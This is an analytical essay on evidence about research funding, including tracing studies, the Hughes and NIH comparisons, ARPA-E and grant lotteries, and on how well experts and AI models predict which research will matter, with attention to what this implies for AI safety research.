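The National Science Foundation (NSF), which mostly funds basic research, sponsored a study by the IIT Research Institute in Chicago. *Technology in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science (TRACES). Volume 1* (1968) covers five innovations: the video tape recorder, the contraceptive pill, the electron microscope, magnetic ferrites (ceramics used in early computer memories), and matrix isolation, which traps short-lived molecules in frozen gas so that chemists can examine them. *Volume 2* contains the working papers and bibliographies.

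The investigators found about 340 key events, some as early as the 1850s. They classed about 70% as non-mission research, done for knowledge with no particular application in view, about 20% as mission-oriented research, and 10% as development. Non-mission research was most common 20 to 30 years before the innovation, and about 90% of it was complete ten years before the innovation.

The choice of technologies probably raised the non-mission share. The electron microscope and matrix isolation are tools for scientists, so their histories contain a lot of science. Hindsight's choice had the opposite effect, because comparing a new torpedo with an old one picks out recent engineering.

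### How the look-back window changes the answer

Suppose investigators trace an imaginary medical scanner that reached hospitals in 2000, and find 28 research events over the previous 50 years.

| Years before the scanner | Directed events | Curiosity-led events | Curiosity-led share of all events so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10 | 5 | 0 | 0% |
| 10–20 | 4 | 1 | 10% |
| 20–30 | 2 | 4 | 31% |
| 30–40 | 1 | 5 | 45% |
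| 40–50 | 0 | 6 | 57% |

The share of the scanner that investigators credit to directed research depends on how far back they look. They will correctly report that directed research produced nine-tenths of it if they stop at 20 years, but that most of it came from research driven by curiosity if they go back 50.

The longer window isn't clearly fairer, because it has no natural end. Investigators who go back far enough will find Maxwell's work behind everything electrical, and the curiosity-led share will keep rising for every technology they study. That shows how much we owe to past scientists, but it doesn't help a funder decide what to do next, because Maxwell's work is finished and anyone can use it for free. Hindsight's short window is arguably more relevant to alignment, where the deadline may be close.

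Hindsight also gives some evidence about delays. Basic research aimed at an assigned problem was used in a weapon about nine years after it was conceived, whereas some undirected research took 20 years or more. In the deadline model described earlier, a mean delay of nine years would give a successful project a 43% chance of proving useful within five years, and a mean delay of 20 years would reduce that to 22%. The real delays for undirected research are probably longer still, since Hindsight only covered research from 1935 onward and couldn't have detected a delay of 50 years.

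### Heart and lung medicine

President Lyndon Johnson said in 1966 that a great deal of basic research had been done and that it was time to "zero in on the targets." Julius Comroe, a physiologist, and Robert Dripps, an anesthesiologist, thought politicians were wrong to apply lessons from weapons to medicine. They published their own tracing study, *Scientific Basis for the Support of Biomedical Science*, in *Science* in 1976.

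Comroe and Dripps asked about 40 physicians to name the most important advances in heart and lung medicine over the previous 30 years, and had another 40 to 50 specialists vote on them. The resulting top ten included heart surgery, drugs for high blood pressure and the prevention of polio. Comroe and Dripps then worked with 144 consultants to list 137 bodies of knowledge that these advances had required. Open-heart surgery, for example, needed blood typing, anticoagulants and a machine to do the work of the heart and lungs. They examined about 4,000 articles and chose 529 as key.

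In 41% of the key articles, the scientists never suggested that their work might bear on a human disease. The share ranged from 16% for polio to 56% for new methods of diagnosis. Comroe and Dripps also classed 62% of the research as basic, and this became the better-known figure. But they called research basic if it looked for the mechanism behind an effect, even when the scientists were openly trying to explain a disease. About 37% of the research was basic with no clinical aim. The other 25% was basic but had a clinical aim, which puts it in Pasteur's corner of Stokes's table.

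Advocates of basic research often cited the study, so a team from the Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity, tried to repeat it for the intensive care of newborn babies. Grant, Green and Mason (2003), in *From Bedside to Bench*, report that they had to give up. Comroe and Dripps hadn't explained how they chose their experts or narrowed down the articles. It was also unclear what should count as essential knowledge. For example, doctors began routinely giving steroids to women at risk of premature labor only after researchers had pooled the results of earlier trials, so the statistical methods for pooling trials would count as essential too, and the history could expand almost without limit.

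Grant and colleagues then tried a more mechanical method. They surveyed British neonatal staff about the most important advances and chose five, including ventilators and steroids given before birth. For each advance they collected papers from 1995 to 1999, took the 5% of references that those papers cited most, and repeated this step until they had four generations of papers. They classed a paper as basic if it appeared in a journal that mostly publishes basic research. In the oldest generation, typically 13 to 21 years older than the newest, the share of papers classed as basic ranged from 2% for ultrasound to 23% for steroids.

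Those shares are too low, because more than a third of the papers were in journals without a classification. Without those papers, the range is 3% to 39%. The top of that range is still far below 62%, but it is close to the share of key articles in the original study that had no clinical aim. The window also matters for steroids, where the basic share rises from 11% in the newest generation to 23% in the oldest, and a fifth generation might have raised it again. The treatment began with a 1969 study of labor in sheep, whose results nobody could have predicted, and most of the papers in the oldest generation are from much later. For ultrasound and intravenous feeding, however, the basic share stayed below 7% in every generation.

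### Millions of patents and papers

Later studies used computers to follow citations on a much larger scale. In *The Dual Frontier* (2017), Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Benjamin Jones measured the distance between 4.8 million American patents and 32 million research articles. If a patent cites an article, both are at distance 1. An article is at distance 2 if no patent cites it but an article at distance 1 does. A patent is at distance 2 if it cites no article but cites a patent at distance 1. Greater distances are counted the same way.

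Ahmadpoor and Jones found that 80% of articles with at least one citation were linked to a later patent by a chain of citations, and that 61% of patents were linked back to an article. The chains were typically two to four citations long. Mathematics was among the fields furthest from patents.

The 80% figure is weaker support for basic research than it sounds, because chains of citations spread very quickly. If a patent cites 10 articles and each of those cites 30 others, the patent can reach up to 9,000 articles in three steps. Most of them will have made little difference to the invention. The finding that articles cited directly by patents also tended to have unusually high impact within science is more informative. It fits Stokes's argument that usefulness and depth can go together, although famous articles are also easier for inventors to find.

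Danielle Li, Pierre Azoulay and Bhaven Sampat started from the research instead of the technology. *The Applied Value of Public Investments in Biomedical Research* (2017) covers about 365,000 grants made between 1980 and 2007 by the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research. Fewer than 10% of the grants led directly to a patent, but about 30% produced an article that a patent later cited. Li and her colleagues also sorted the grants into basic and applied, for example by whether they concerned a particular disease, and found no systematic difference in how likely the two kinds were to be linked to a patent.

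This is better evidence than the earlier studies because it includes grants that led nowhere. It suggests that a medical funder who insists on a named disease neither gains nor loses much in patents. But the NIH has a medical mission, and its reviewers had already judged all these proposals worth funding. Its basic grants went to people studying cells and proteins, who were less free than Maxwell was. Patent citations are also a weak sign of value, since many patents don't protect anything that anyone sells.

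### Who paid and what they counted

| Study | Main sponsor | How far back | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hindsight | Defense Department | Mostly to 1945 | 9% science, almost none of it undirected |
| TRACES | National Science Foundation | To the 1850s | About 70% non-mission |
| Comroe and Dripps | National Heart and Lung Institute | No fixed limit | 41% with no clinical aim, 62% basic |
| Grant and colleagues | British National Health Service | Four generations of citations | 2% to 23% in basic journals |

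The first three studies produced results that suited their backers. Hindsight found that the Defense Department had directly funded 85% of the events behind its own weapons, and the NSF's study found that innovation depends on the kind of research the NSF supports. The choice of technologies and dates was enough to produce these results without falsifying anything. Grant and colleagues are a partial exception. They worked for the Wellcome Trust, which was putting more of its money into basic research at the time, and their result did not support that shift.

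The definitions differ so much that the same paper could count as basic research in one study and directed research in another. Suppose a physiologist investigates how a damaged heart valve raises the pressure in the lungs. Hindsight would have called this directed research, and Comroe and Dripps would have called it both basic and clinically oriented. Grant and colleagues would have classified it by the journal it appeared in. The four studies classified only the work or its stated purpose, so none would have recorded whether the physiologist chose the question by taste or by reasoning about patients.

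Hindsight also gave every event the same weight, so the transistor counted no more than a welding technique. The Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering defended this by arguing that a transistor would be of little use in a missile's computer if the other components were still bulky and unreliable. Although the computer needed all its parts, some would have been much easier to replace than others, and a count of events can't show which.

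Some of the counting was reliable. Two teams studied the same torpedo separately. One found almost 40% more events than the other, but both sets of events had much the same mix of sponsors, costs and laboratories. So the teams applied their rules consistently, though the rules could still have been wrong.

### Influence without a citation

Engineers learn a lot of science that they never trace to a source. Hindsight's teams found that engineers mostly used older physics in its textbook form, as simple equations or tables, and that new results usually spread through personal contact. The project's leaders thought undirected research had contributed mainly by educating the people who later made the inventions. Engineers who are asked where an idea came from are unlikely to mention a physics course they took 20 years earlier.

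Citations miss even more of this, because people rarely cite conversations or skills. In *Lens or Prism?* (2013), Michael Roach and Wesley Cohen compared patent citations with a survey of industrial laboratories. They found that citations captured published knowledge reasonably well, but missed knowledge that came through contracts and private contacts, and knowledge that companies used in their own basic research. They concluded that studies based on patent citations can substantially underestimate the influence of public research.

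Citations can exaggerate influence too. Lawyers and patent examiners add references for legal reasons, and scientists cite papers they hardly used. Grant and colleagues had an expert check the newest papers on steroids, and the expert found that 20% were irrelevant to the treatment.

### Success rates per dollar

Like the case histories, a tracing study leaves out most of the research that failed. Hindsight shows how much can be left out. Among events that the Defense Department funded, the median cost was about $45,000 for technology and $60,000 for science. Even if the average was ten times as high, all 710 events together would have cost only about 3% to 4% of the $10 billion that the department spent. Some of the remaining money paid for events the teams had no time to document, or for research that went into other equipment. The rest paid for research that led nowhere, and nobody knows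 how much of it was directed or undirected.

Hindsight's final report nevertheless suggests that a science budget might be about a tenth the size of a weapons technology budget, which roughly matches each field's share of the events. This would make sense only if both kinds of research had produced equally many successes per dollar and would continue to do so, which the list of events can't show.

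The project's leaders didn't study failures, partly because they found them hard to define. The Navaho missile never entered service, but its engineers developed guidance systems, computers and rocket engines that later missiles used. A tracing study can find a failed program like the Navaho because later technologies used its results, but it will miss any program whose results were never used.

Azoulay, Li, Sampat and Joshua Graff Zivin came closer to measuring a return per dollar in *Public R&D Investments and Private-Sector Patenting* (2019). Quirks in how the NIH ranks applications give some research areas more money than others for reasons unrelated to their promise, which allows a reasonably fair comparison. An extra $10 million led to between two and three additional patents by companies. About half of these patents concerned a different disease from the one the money was meant for,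 so even a funder with a clear mission was often wrong about where its research would be useful. However, the study compared areas with more money to areas with less, and the scientists in both worked under the same rules.

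## What happens when funders give scientists more freedom

To compare funding rules, economists take similar scientists who worked under different rules and count what each group produced, including work that nobody used. Because this method starts with researchers instead of discoveries, it avoids much of the survivorship bias in case histories and tracing studies. It also gives some idea of what would have happened under different rules.

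If a scientist trains three graduate students and publishes ten papers in the two years after winning a grant, those numbers don't measure what the grant achieved. As Azoulay and Li (2022) point out in *Scientific Grant Funding*, a scientist good enough to win it might have done nearly as well without it. The best solution is to choose winners at random from the qualified applicants and compare them with those not chosen. Otherwise, economists can compare applicants who narrowly won with applicants who narrowly lost, or match winners with other scientists who have similar records. Matching is the least reliable of these methods because it can only account for recorded differences.

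### Howard Hughes investigators and their peers

The best-known comparison, which uses matching, is between the Howard Hughes Medical Institute and the NIH. The institute, a private American funder, appoints university scientists for five years at a time and lets them change direction without asking permission. According to Azoulay and Li, its first renewal decision is fairly lenient and depends mostly on whether the scientist has used the freedom to branch out. The standard NIH grant pays for a particular proposal for three to five years, and its renewal depends more on results.

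*Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) compares 73 scientists whom Hughes appointed between 1993 and 1995 with 393 NIH-funded scientists who had won prestigious early-career prizes, which made them plausible candidates for a Hughes appointment. It estimates each scientist's chance of being appointed from characteristics such as career stage, earlier papers and earlier funding, and gives more weight to the prizewinners who most resembled the Hughes group. It then compares how much each group's output changed after the appointment date, so that any lasting difference in talent between the groups cancels out.

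The Hughes appointment raised a scientist's output of papers by about 39%, and it raised the number of papers in the most-cited 1% by about 96% over what the comparison predicted. Appointed scientists also published about 35% more flops, meaning papers that drew fewer citations than their least-cited paper from before the appointment, after adjusting for age. The keywords on their papers became more novel and changed more from their earlier work, and a wider range of journals cited the papers.

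The scientists published 35% more flops but also 39% more papers, so the share of flops hardly changed. The change in keywords is therefore better evidence that they explored than the number of flops is. Azoulay and his colleagues took the flops as a sign that the scientists were taking more risks, reasoning that failures should have become rarer if Hughes had merely picked people who were about to become stars.

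The matching doesn't rule out other explanations. Hughes interviews its finalists and may notice promise that doesn't show in a publication list. An appointment also brings extra money, which could lead to more papers even without more freedom. Prestige seems less important. In *Matthew: Effect or Fable?* (2014), Azoulay, Toby Stuart and Yanbo Wang found that a Hughes appointment led people to cite the scientist's earlier papers more often, but the increase was small and brief.

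### Freedom, duration and tolerance of failure

Hughes investigators differ from NIH grantees in at least three ways that people often lump together as "freedom." They can change their topic or method, they can expect support for longer, and an early failure is less likely to end their funding. Since Hughes gives all three at once, the study can't show how much each contributes.

In theoretical work, Gustavo Manso argued that the best way to motivate exploration is to tolerate early failure and reward long-term success.

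A scientist has a known method that works on half of her projects. She could instead try a new method, which has a one-in-four chance of being good and working 90% of the time, but otherwise works only 10% of the time. Her first project with the new method has a 30% chance of success. If that project succeeds, the method is probably good, and her chance of success on each later project rises to 70%. If it fails, she can return to the known method. The table gives the expected number of successes when she sticks with her choice after the first project.

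| Funding rule | Start with known method | Start with new method |
|---|---|---|
| Early failure tolerated, 2 later projects | 1.50 | 1.42 |
| Early failure tolerated, 10 later projects | 5.50 | 5.90 |
| Early failure ends funding, 10 later projects | 3.00 | 2.40 |
| Early failure tolerated, 10 later projects, no change of method allowed | 5.50 | 3.30 |

Trying a new method is worthwhile for a scientist only if she has enough later projects to use what she learns, can survive a failure, and can change course afterward. If a funder offers ten-year grants but cancels them after one bad result, scientists will still do cautious research.

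Funders seem to penalize risky research when they renew grants. In *Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?*, Azoulay and Greenblatt (2025) examined more than 100,000 standard NIH grants from 1980 to 2015. They measured risk in four ways, including how far scientists moved from their own earlier work and how much they stood out from others in their field. By all four measures, the NIH renewed riskier grants at markedly lower rates, even after controlling for differences between the scientists, their institutions and the grants. The gap was larger for new investigators. This is a correlation, and some of the risky work may have deserved to lose its funding, but a scientist who sees the pattern has good reason to choose safer projects.

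The evidence that grant length matters by itself is weaker. When economists offered a national sample of American professors hypothetical grants of different sizes and lengths, longer grants made only the tenured professors more willing to take risks, and only slightly. The professors would give up very little money for extra years. These answers are about hypothetical grants, but they fit the example above, because tenure protects professors when their work fails.

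Career stage also mattered in Europe, but in the opposite direction. *The geography of novel and atypical research* (2025) reviews a study of the European Research Council, which gives individual scientists large grants for projects they propose. Early-career winners were more likely than unsuccessful applicants to do risky research afterward, but the grants had no such effect on advanced researchers. The paper also reviews a study from Japan, where competitive funding was associated with more novel work only among high-status scientists, and with less novel work among low-status ones. A secure grant may therefore lead a young scientist to take more risks, but competing for money can make a low-status scientist more cautious.

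Results also depend on what people measure. The NIH funds university research and also runs its own laboratories, where scientists get steadier support. A comparison of spending from 2009 to 2019 found that university grants produced more papers and citations per dollar. The NIH's own laboratories produced more work per dollar that influenced later clinical studies, which is closer to the agency's purpose.

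### What it costs to change a scientist's topic

A funder that wants work on a neglected problem can leave scientists free and hope they choose it, or offer money for it. The NIH offers money through targeted calls, in which one of its institutes describes a topic and invites applications. In *The Elasticity of Science*, Myers (2020) used these calls to estimate how much money it takes to get scientists to change topics. He measured how closely each call's text resembled each scientist's earlier work, then looked at who applied and how much money was on offer. His model also accounted for scientists avoiding calls that will attract strong competitors.

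Scientists mostly applied for grants close to their existing work. In *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), the American Economic Association reports that having work in the top 1% of similarity to a funding call had roughly 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile. The amount of money mattered much less. According to the abstract of an earlier draft of Myers's paper, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), moving a scientist's direction by one standard deviation, which he calls "a qualitatively small difference," took four times the usual funds, or an extra $1 million a year.

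Myers found that funders have to pay heavily to overrule scientists' own choices, but also that targeted calls attracted more productive scientists, which might more than make up for the extra cost. His draft concluded that directed and undirected research had quite similar costs and benefits at the NIH's current levels of spending, so his results don't show that steering is a bad use of money.

Grant money may not be what changes scientists' research topics. Mancuso and Broström (2026), in *Do mission-oriented grant schemes shape the direction of science?*, followed scientists who applied to targeted calls and matched scientists who did not. The applicants' research moved toward the topic of the call, but rejected applicants moved about as much as winners. Writing a proposal may commit people to a subject, which they then pursue with other money. In that case, a funder could redirect many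 more people than it pays. Or the applicants may already have been moving toward the topic, in which case the call redirected almost nobody. Mancuso and Broström don't claim to have separated these explanations.

### Where the benefits of directed money go

Even scientists who stay on a funder's topic may produce results that are useful elsewhere. *Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting* estimates that about half of the company patents that came from extra NIH money were for a different disease from the one the money was meant for. The estimate relies on the fact that committees organized by scientific subject rank NIH grant applications, but institutes organized mostly by disease fund them. Suppose two applications both rank 12th out of 100 in their committees, but one goes to an institute that can fund the top 15 and the other to an institute that can fund only the top 10.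 The first application's research area gets extra money for a reason that has little to do with its promise, so the economists could compare areas that got extra money this way with areas that did not.

The NIH can welcome these unplanned benefits, since a treatment for an unexpected disease is still a treatment. But a funder who counts only the benefits in its chosen area will miss about half of the total, at least when benefit is measured by patents. Any theory of impact that includes only one chain of consequences has the same problem.

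### Papers and patents at ARPA-E

ARPA-E, the US Department of Energy's version of DARPA, gives its researchers much less freedom than Hughes does. Like DARPA's managers, its program directors choose the problem and the teams, and they keep intervening once projects are underway. Azoulay and Li describe an analysis of the agency's internal records which found that staff often modified projects, especially their timelines, and reacted more to poor performance than to strong. Teams must also write a plan for getting their technology to market before they receive any money.

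*Simultaneous Pursuit of Discovery and Invention in the US Department of Energy* (Goldstein and Narayanamurti, 2018) examined nearly 4,000 awards that the department made from 2010 to 2015, mostly to companies and universities. Awards from ARPA-E, which directs the research it funds, had at least five times the odds of producing both a paper and a patent, compared with similar awards from the rest of the department. For example, if 2% of the other awards produced both, fivefold odds would mean that about 9% of ARPA-E's did. If direction stifled science, we would expect ARPA-E to produce patents and little else, but Goldstein and Narayanamurti found no sign that its results came at the expense of new scientific knowledge.

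Stokes would have predicted this result for research in Pasteur's corner of his table, but it has two weaknesses. ARPA-E's directors choose projects at the stage where a publishable result might also be patentable, so the higher odds could come more from which projects they choose than from how they manage them. And a team that has already written a commercial plan has more reason to file a patent, whether or not it has invented anything better.

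ARPA-E also shows that a funder can tolerate failure without giving scientists much freedom. Its directors will back an idea that is likely to fail, but they won't wait long for it to recover, whereas Hughes is patient with its scientists. The two have never competed on the same problems, and the studies count different outputs, so nobody can tell from this evidence which arrangement produces more good science. Azoulay and Li think that direction from above makes most sense when the funder can specify the result it wants, and that funders who can't should let researchers propose the work.

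### Grant lotteries

Random selection would answer the doubts about matching, because applicants who lose the draw differ from the winners only by luck, which makes them an ideal control group. It has also become practical. Several funders, including the Swiss National Science Foundation and the Swedish research council Formas, have begun using partial lotteries, in which reviewers still judge the proposals but chance decides among those they can't reliably separate.

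Most research on funding lotteries so far examines whether they are fair, cheap and acceptable to applicants, and much less examines what the winners discover. *Smooth Partial Lotteries for Stable Randomized Selection* (2026) is about designing lotteries so that a tiny change in a proposal's score doesn't cause a large jump in its chances. It cites a study of a German program in which holding a lottery before peer review was associated with a higher share of women and lower estimated costs. Neither result shows whether the science improved.

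A lottery that gives winners a grant and losers nothing also measures only the value of money. To measure the value of freedom, a funder would have to give everyone the same amount and choose at random which scientists may change direction and which must follow their proposals. Azoulay and Li urge funders to run experiments like this before adopting fashionable ideas such as "people not projects" and lotteries.

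Such an experiment would have to be large, because breakthroughs are rare. If 2% of scientists made a breakthrough under the old rules and 4% under the new ones, a funder would need about 1,140 scientists in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance. The NIH could run an experiment that large, but a funder of AI safety research almost certainly could not. It would have to measure something more common, such as whether researchers changed topic or abandoned weak projects sooner.

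### From elite biologists to safety teams

The Hughes scientists had shown good judgment for years before they got more freedom. Most had their own laboratories and secure university jobs, and a failed project did them little harm. Many AI safety researchers are in their twenties and live on short-term grants or work on a company team. The European results give some reason to think that security would make them bolder, but funders have much less of a track record to go on when deciding whom to trust.

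Hughes also gives its freedom to the head of a laboratory, whose students and junior scientists generally work on questions the head has approved. The closest equivalent in AI safety is a team lead who can change the team's direction without permission from executives or donors. So the study gives little support to letting every team member follow a separate interest. It also doesn't show whether the scientists chose their questions by taste or by likely impact.

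A funder with many projects can tolerate failures better than a small team can. If each bold project has an independent 5% chance of a major success, a funder with 40 projects has an 87% chance of at least one, while a team with three has a 14% chance. A strategy that leaves most grantees with nothing can still suit the funder, but a small team that adopts it will probably fail. The team needs either a backer who judges it as one bet among many or some safer work alongside the bold project.

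Myers's estimates of switching costs, however, are probably too high for AI safety researchers. A biologist who changes subject may need new animals, equipment and years of specialized knowledge, whereas many safety projects use the same models and programming tools. Azoulay and Li also read Myers's results as showing that younger scientists are cheaper to redirect, and AI safety is a young field. This weakens one practical argument for letting researchers stay with the subjects their taste led them to. It also means that researchers who choose freely and choose badly can switch to something else fairly easily.

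A deadline reduces the value of exploration more when each project takes longer. In the invented example above, the new method is the better choice only if the scientist can do at least four more projects after the first. If she has five years left and each project takes two years, she should stay with the known method. If each takes six months, she has time for nine more after the first, so the new method is worth trying. Many experiments on AI models take weeks or months, so a safety team could give its members real freedom to explore even under a fairly short deadline, if it also finds out quickly when an idea has failed. Azoulay and Li accept that governments may reasonably favor short-term work in a war or a pandemic, when a late answer is little use.

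The measures of success are the part of this evidence that applies least well to AI safety. Highly cited papers are a tolerable sign of progress in biology, where other laboratories test the claims they build on. In AI safety, a paper can attract citations because it makes models more capable, or because it introduces a method that many people enjoy using. Unexpected uses are also less welcome in AI safety. The public gains when half the patents from cancer funding help people with other diseases, but a safety finding could do more harm than good if half its uses are in building more powerful AI. A safety funder that copied Hughes would still need its own way to tell whether the extra freedom had made anyone safer.

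## How well experts and AI models predict which research will matter

Anyone who chooses a research project is making a prediction. Researchers who rely on taste predict that a question will be fruitful, while those who rely on a theory of impact predict what answering it will lead to. Several groups have tested such predictions by recording experts' opinions of a piece of research and checking what became of it. Recently they have begun to test AI models too.

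### Grant reviewers' scores

NIH review committees give each grant application a percentile score from 0 (best) to 100 (worst), and the agency mostly funds applications in order of score until the money runs out. In 2015 the economists Danielle Li and Leila Agha compared these scores with the later output of 137,215 grants funded between 1980 and 2008.

A grant that scored about ten percentile points worse than another led on average to 15% fewer citations, 14% fewer patents and 19% fewer papers in the most-cited 1% of their year. Li and Agha adjusted these figures for the subject, the year and the applicant's record, including earlier papers, earlier grants and institution. That record explained only about a quarter of the link between scores and citations, so the reviewers apparently saw something in the proposals that the record didn't show.

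The NIH asked its reviewers to judge scientific and technical merit and didn't require them to explain how a project would lead to a treatment. Their scores still predicted patents about as well as they predicted citations. This is mild evidence for taste, because judgments of scientific quality also helped predict practical use. However, the NIH's criteria included "significance," so some reviewers may have been informally forecasting impact.

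The economist Lars Lefgren said in Science News' *A peer-reviewed study finds value in peer-reviewed research* that reviewers "do on average have a clue." That average is less helpful for choosing between two good proposals. In *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016) reanalyzed the same data but kept only the 102,740 grants that scored 20 or better, because the NIH by then seldom funded grants with worse scores. Within this group, the scores explained only about 1% of the variation in output. Given one grant with above-median citations and one with below-median citations, someone using the scores would pick the more cited one about 54% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Of the 1,987 grants with a perfect score, 334 produced no citations.

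Fang and colleagues suggested a partial lottery among the best fifth of applications, or a choice based on the agency's priorities. Their results don't contradict Li and Agha's, because with more than 100,000 grants, a small average difference can be real but nearly useless for choosing between two grants.

### What the funded grants hide

Both analyses left out the applications that the NIH rejected. Scientists who don't get a grant may produce less because they lack money, so comparing them with funded scientists would mix up the reviewers' foresight with the effect of the money. But leaving out the rejected applications makes the reviewers look less skilled than they are.

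Something similar happens at a music school that admits the best fifth of its applicants by audition. Audition marks may barely predict which students do best in their final year, because the comparison leaves out the applicants who couldn't play in tune. Statisticians call this *restriction of range*.

Suppose the NIH funded every application, and reviewers' scores explained 9% of the variation in results. If scores and results both followed a bell curve, the same scores would explain only about 2% of the variation within the best-scoring fifth, even though the reviewers were just as good. The 1% that Fang and colleagues found therefore probably understates how well reviewers can tell strong applications from weak ones.

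The lower figure is still the relevant one for many decisions. A funder of AI safety research can probably trust experts to spot proposals with serious flaws. If twenty proposals remain and it has money for five, it has much less reason to trust the experts' ranking of them.

In the NIH data, somebody overruled the reviewers to fund about 1% of the grants, which had scores worse than 50. These grants led to more citations than their scores would suggest, presumably because NIH officials had picked them for a particular reason. This favors letting an individual act on a strong conviction, but officials did so too rarely for anyone to conclude that they should do it often.

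### Papers that leading journals rejected

Experts' misses are easier to see at journals, because authors usually publish a rejected paper somewhere else. Siler, Lee and Bero (2015), in *Measuring the effectiveness of scientific gatekeeping*, followed 1,008 manuscripts submitted to three leading medical journals. The papers that editors and reviewers liked better generally got more citations. But the three journals rejected the 14 most cited of the 808 papers that were eventually published, and editors turned down 12 of those without sending them to reviewers.

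The rejection of all 14 papers is less surprising than it looks, because the journals accepted only 62 of the manuscripts. If they had picked 62 of the 808 papers at random, they would still have had about a one-in-three chance of missing all 14. Editors also rejected about three-quarters of all the manuscripts without review, so rejecting 12 of the 14 that way is close to their usual rate. The result does suggest that editors had little ability to recognize outstanding work, especially since publication in a famous journal would have brought an accepted paper extra citations. It doesn't show that they were prejudiced against such work.

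Ordinary rejections seem to have been more accurate. *The effectiveness of journals as arbiters of scientific impact*, a study of ecology journals, found that rejected papers later gained only about 40% as many citations as the median paper in the journal that finally published them. Each comparison is between papers in the same journal, so differences in journal prestige can't explain the gap.

Li and Agha's results are more encouraging about predicting exceptional work. Grants with scores ten points worse produced 22% fewer papers in the top 0.1% by citations, a larger drop than for citations in general. But they studied only proposals that the NIH funded, so they could not count exceptional ones that it rejected. The medical journals' worst misses were all papers that they had rejected.

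### Training a model on citations

In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) trained AI models to make this kind of judgment. They assembled 720,341 pairs of papers, about 83% of them from physics. The papers in each pair came from the same subfield and about the same time, but their citation counts differed by at least eight and by at least 30% of the larger count.

Tong and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a model they call Scientific Judge. For each pair of papers, the model read both titles, abstracts and dates, reasoned in writing, and named the paper it expected to have more citations. It made several attempts at each pair and earned one point for each correct answer. The training then made the reasoning in the higher-scoring attempts more likely.

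The test used 1,000 new pairs of papers with wider gaps in citations. An answer counted as correct only if the model chose the right paper in both orders of presentation, so random guessing would have scored 25%.

| Model | All fields | Computer science |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B before training | 69.7% | 73.4% |
| Qwen3-30B after training (Scientific Judge) | 82.7% | 83.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.6% | 87.5% |
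| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 68.7% | 73.0% |

The training greatly improved a fairly small model. But OpenAI's GPT-5.4 did about as well without it, and did better in computer science, the field closest to alignment.

Scientific Judge also scored 83.1% on pairs of papers from 2025, although its training pairs ended in 2024. The training still helped when Tong and colleagues matched the papers by author and institution, so the model wasn't just detecting the work of well-known laboratories. A version trained only on computer science papers also improved at judging physics and mathematics papers, which suggests that some of what makes a paper popular is shared across fields.

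Tong and colleagues then used a smaller version of the judge to train a second model to propose research. For each starting paper, this model wrote several follow-up ideas, the judge compared every idea with every other, and each idea's share of wins was its reward. Three other AI models picked the trained model's ideas over those of its untrained version about 80% of the time. Nobody carried out the ideas, so this shows only that the model learned to produce ideas that other AI models rate more highly.

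### What citations miss

Tong and colleagues define taste as the ability to judge and propose ideas with long-term impact, and they measure impact by citations. But Scientific Judge works from abstracts, which usually report what the researchers found. It therefore mostly predicts how other scientists will receive findings, which someone choosing a project doesn't have yet.

Citations also measure popularity, which can come from usefulness, importance or fashion. A model trained on physics papers from the early 2000s would have correctly learned that work on supersymmetry attracts citations, but not whether the particles the theory predicts exist.

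Influence can also come late. Karikó and Weissman's 2005 paper on altered mRNA drew little attention for years. Tong and colleagues acknowledge this problem, which particularly affects their test on later papers. They counted citations in July 2026, when the oldest papers in that test had been out for only about a year and a half, so a high score means the model can predict what will be popular soon after publication.

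The studies of grants and journals have the same weakness, although Li and Agha partly avoid it by also counting patents. For a safety organization, all these results show at most that experts and models can predict what scientists will cite, but a theory of impact has to predict whether a finding will make an AI system safer.

### How far safety researchers agree

In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested judgments about safety projects directly. They had Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 proposals for safety experiments and recruited ten safety researchers, with six months to four years of experience, to score them from 1 to 5. Four researchers scored each proposal alone, then discussed it in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues checked how often a researcher's preference between two proposals for the same problem matched the preferences of the two people in the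 other pair.

| Researcher's stated confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| **All judgments** | **53%** | **49%** |

Overall, the researchers agreed about half the time, as would be expected by chance. Discussion didn't help in general, but researchers who still felt strongly afterward agreed with outsiders 68% of the time. That figure is a rough estimate because it comes from only 65 cases, less than a fifth of the comparisons. Still, it suggests that a safety researcher's taste deserves more weight when the researcher is sure, and that people often know when they are guessing.

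Restriction of range may have lowered the agreement here too, because the same model wrote all the proposals in the same way and many were probably of similar quality. When Baig and colleagues kept only strong judgments in which the scores differed by at least two points, and limited how often any proposal could appear, agreement rose to 77%. Some disagreements were about whether a technique would work, and others arose because someone had misread the text.

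The 92 pairs left after this filtering became a test for AI models. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, matched the researchers' preferences 60% of the time, and most of the others did no better than chance. In the LessWrong discussion of *TASTE*, a reader objected that the researchers had been able to talk to one another and the models hadn't. The reply was that the objection was valid, but that giving a model more time to reason was a fairer way to help it. Fable 5 improved from 48% to 60% with more reasoning.

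TASTE measures agreement among researchers, who can agree and still be wrong. Physicists who believed in naturalness, for example, agreed for decades. If most of the raters learned their taste in the same few programs, high agreement might only reflect their shared training. Low agreement is more informative, because when two researchers rank a pair of proposals in opposite orders, at least one must be wrong.

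### Choosing the next experiment

AI models have done much better at a narrower task. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) gave models and human experts eight open-ended problems in AI research, such as selecting training data or making a model resist hostile prompts. Each model or expert decided which experiments to run and what to conclude from them. The same separate AI agent wrote the code and reported the results for everyone, so programming skill couldn't affect the comparison much.

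Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on one powerful AI chip. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, at least two for each problem, and used the best human attempt at each as the standard. They compared how much computing time the model and the expert needed to reach the same score. If the expert took 40 hours to reach a score that the model reached in 20, the model was twice as efficient.

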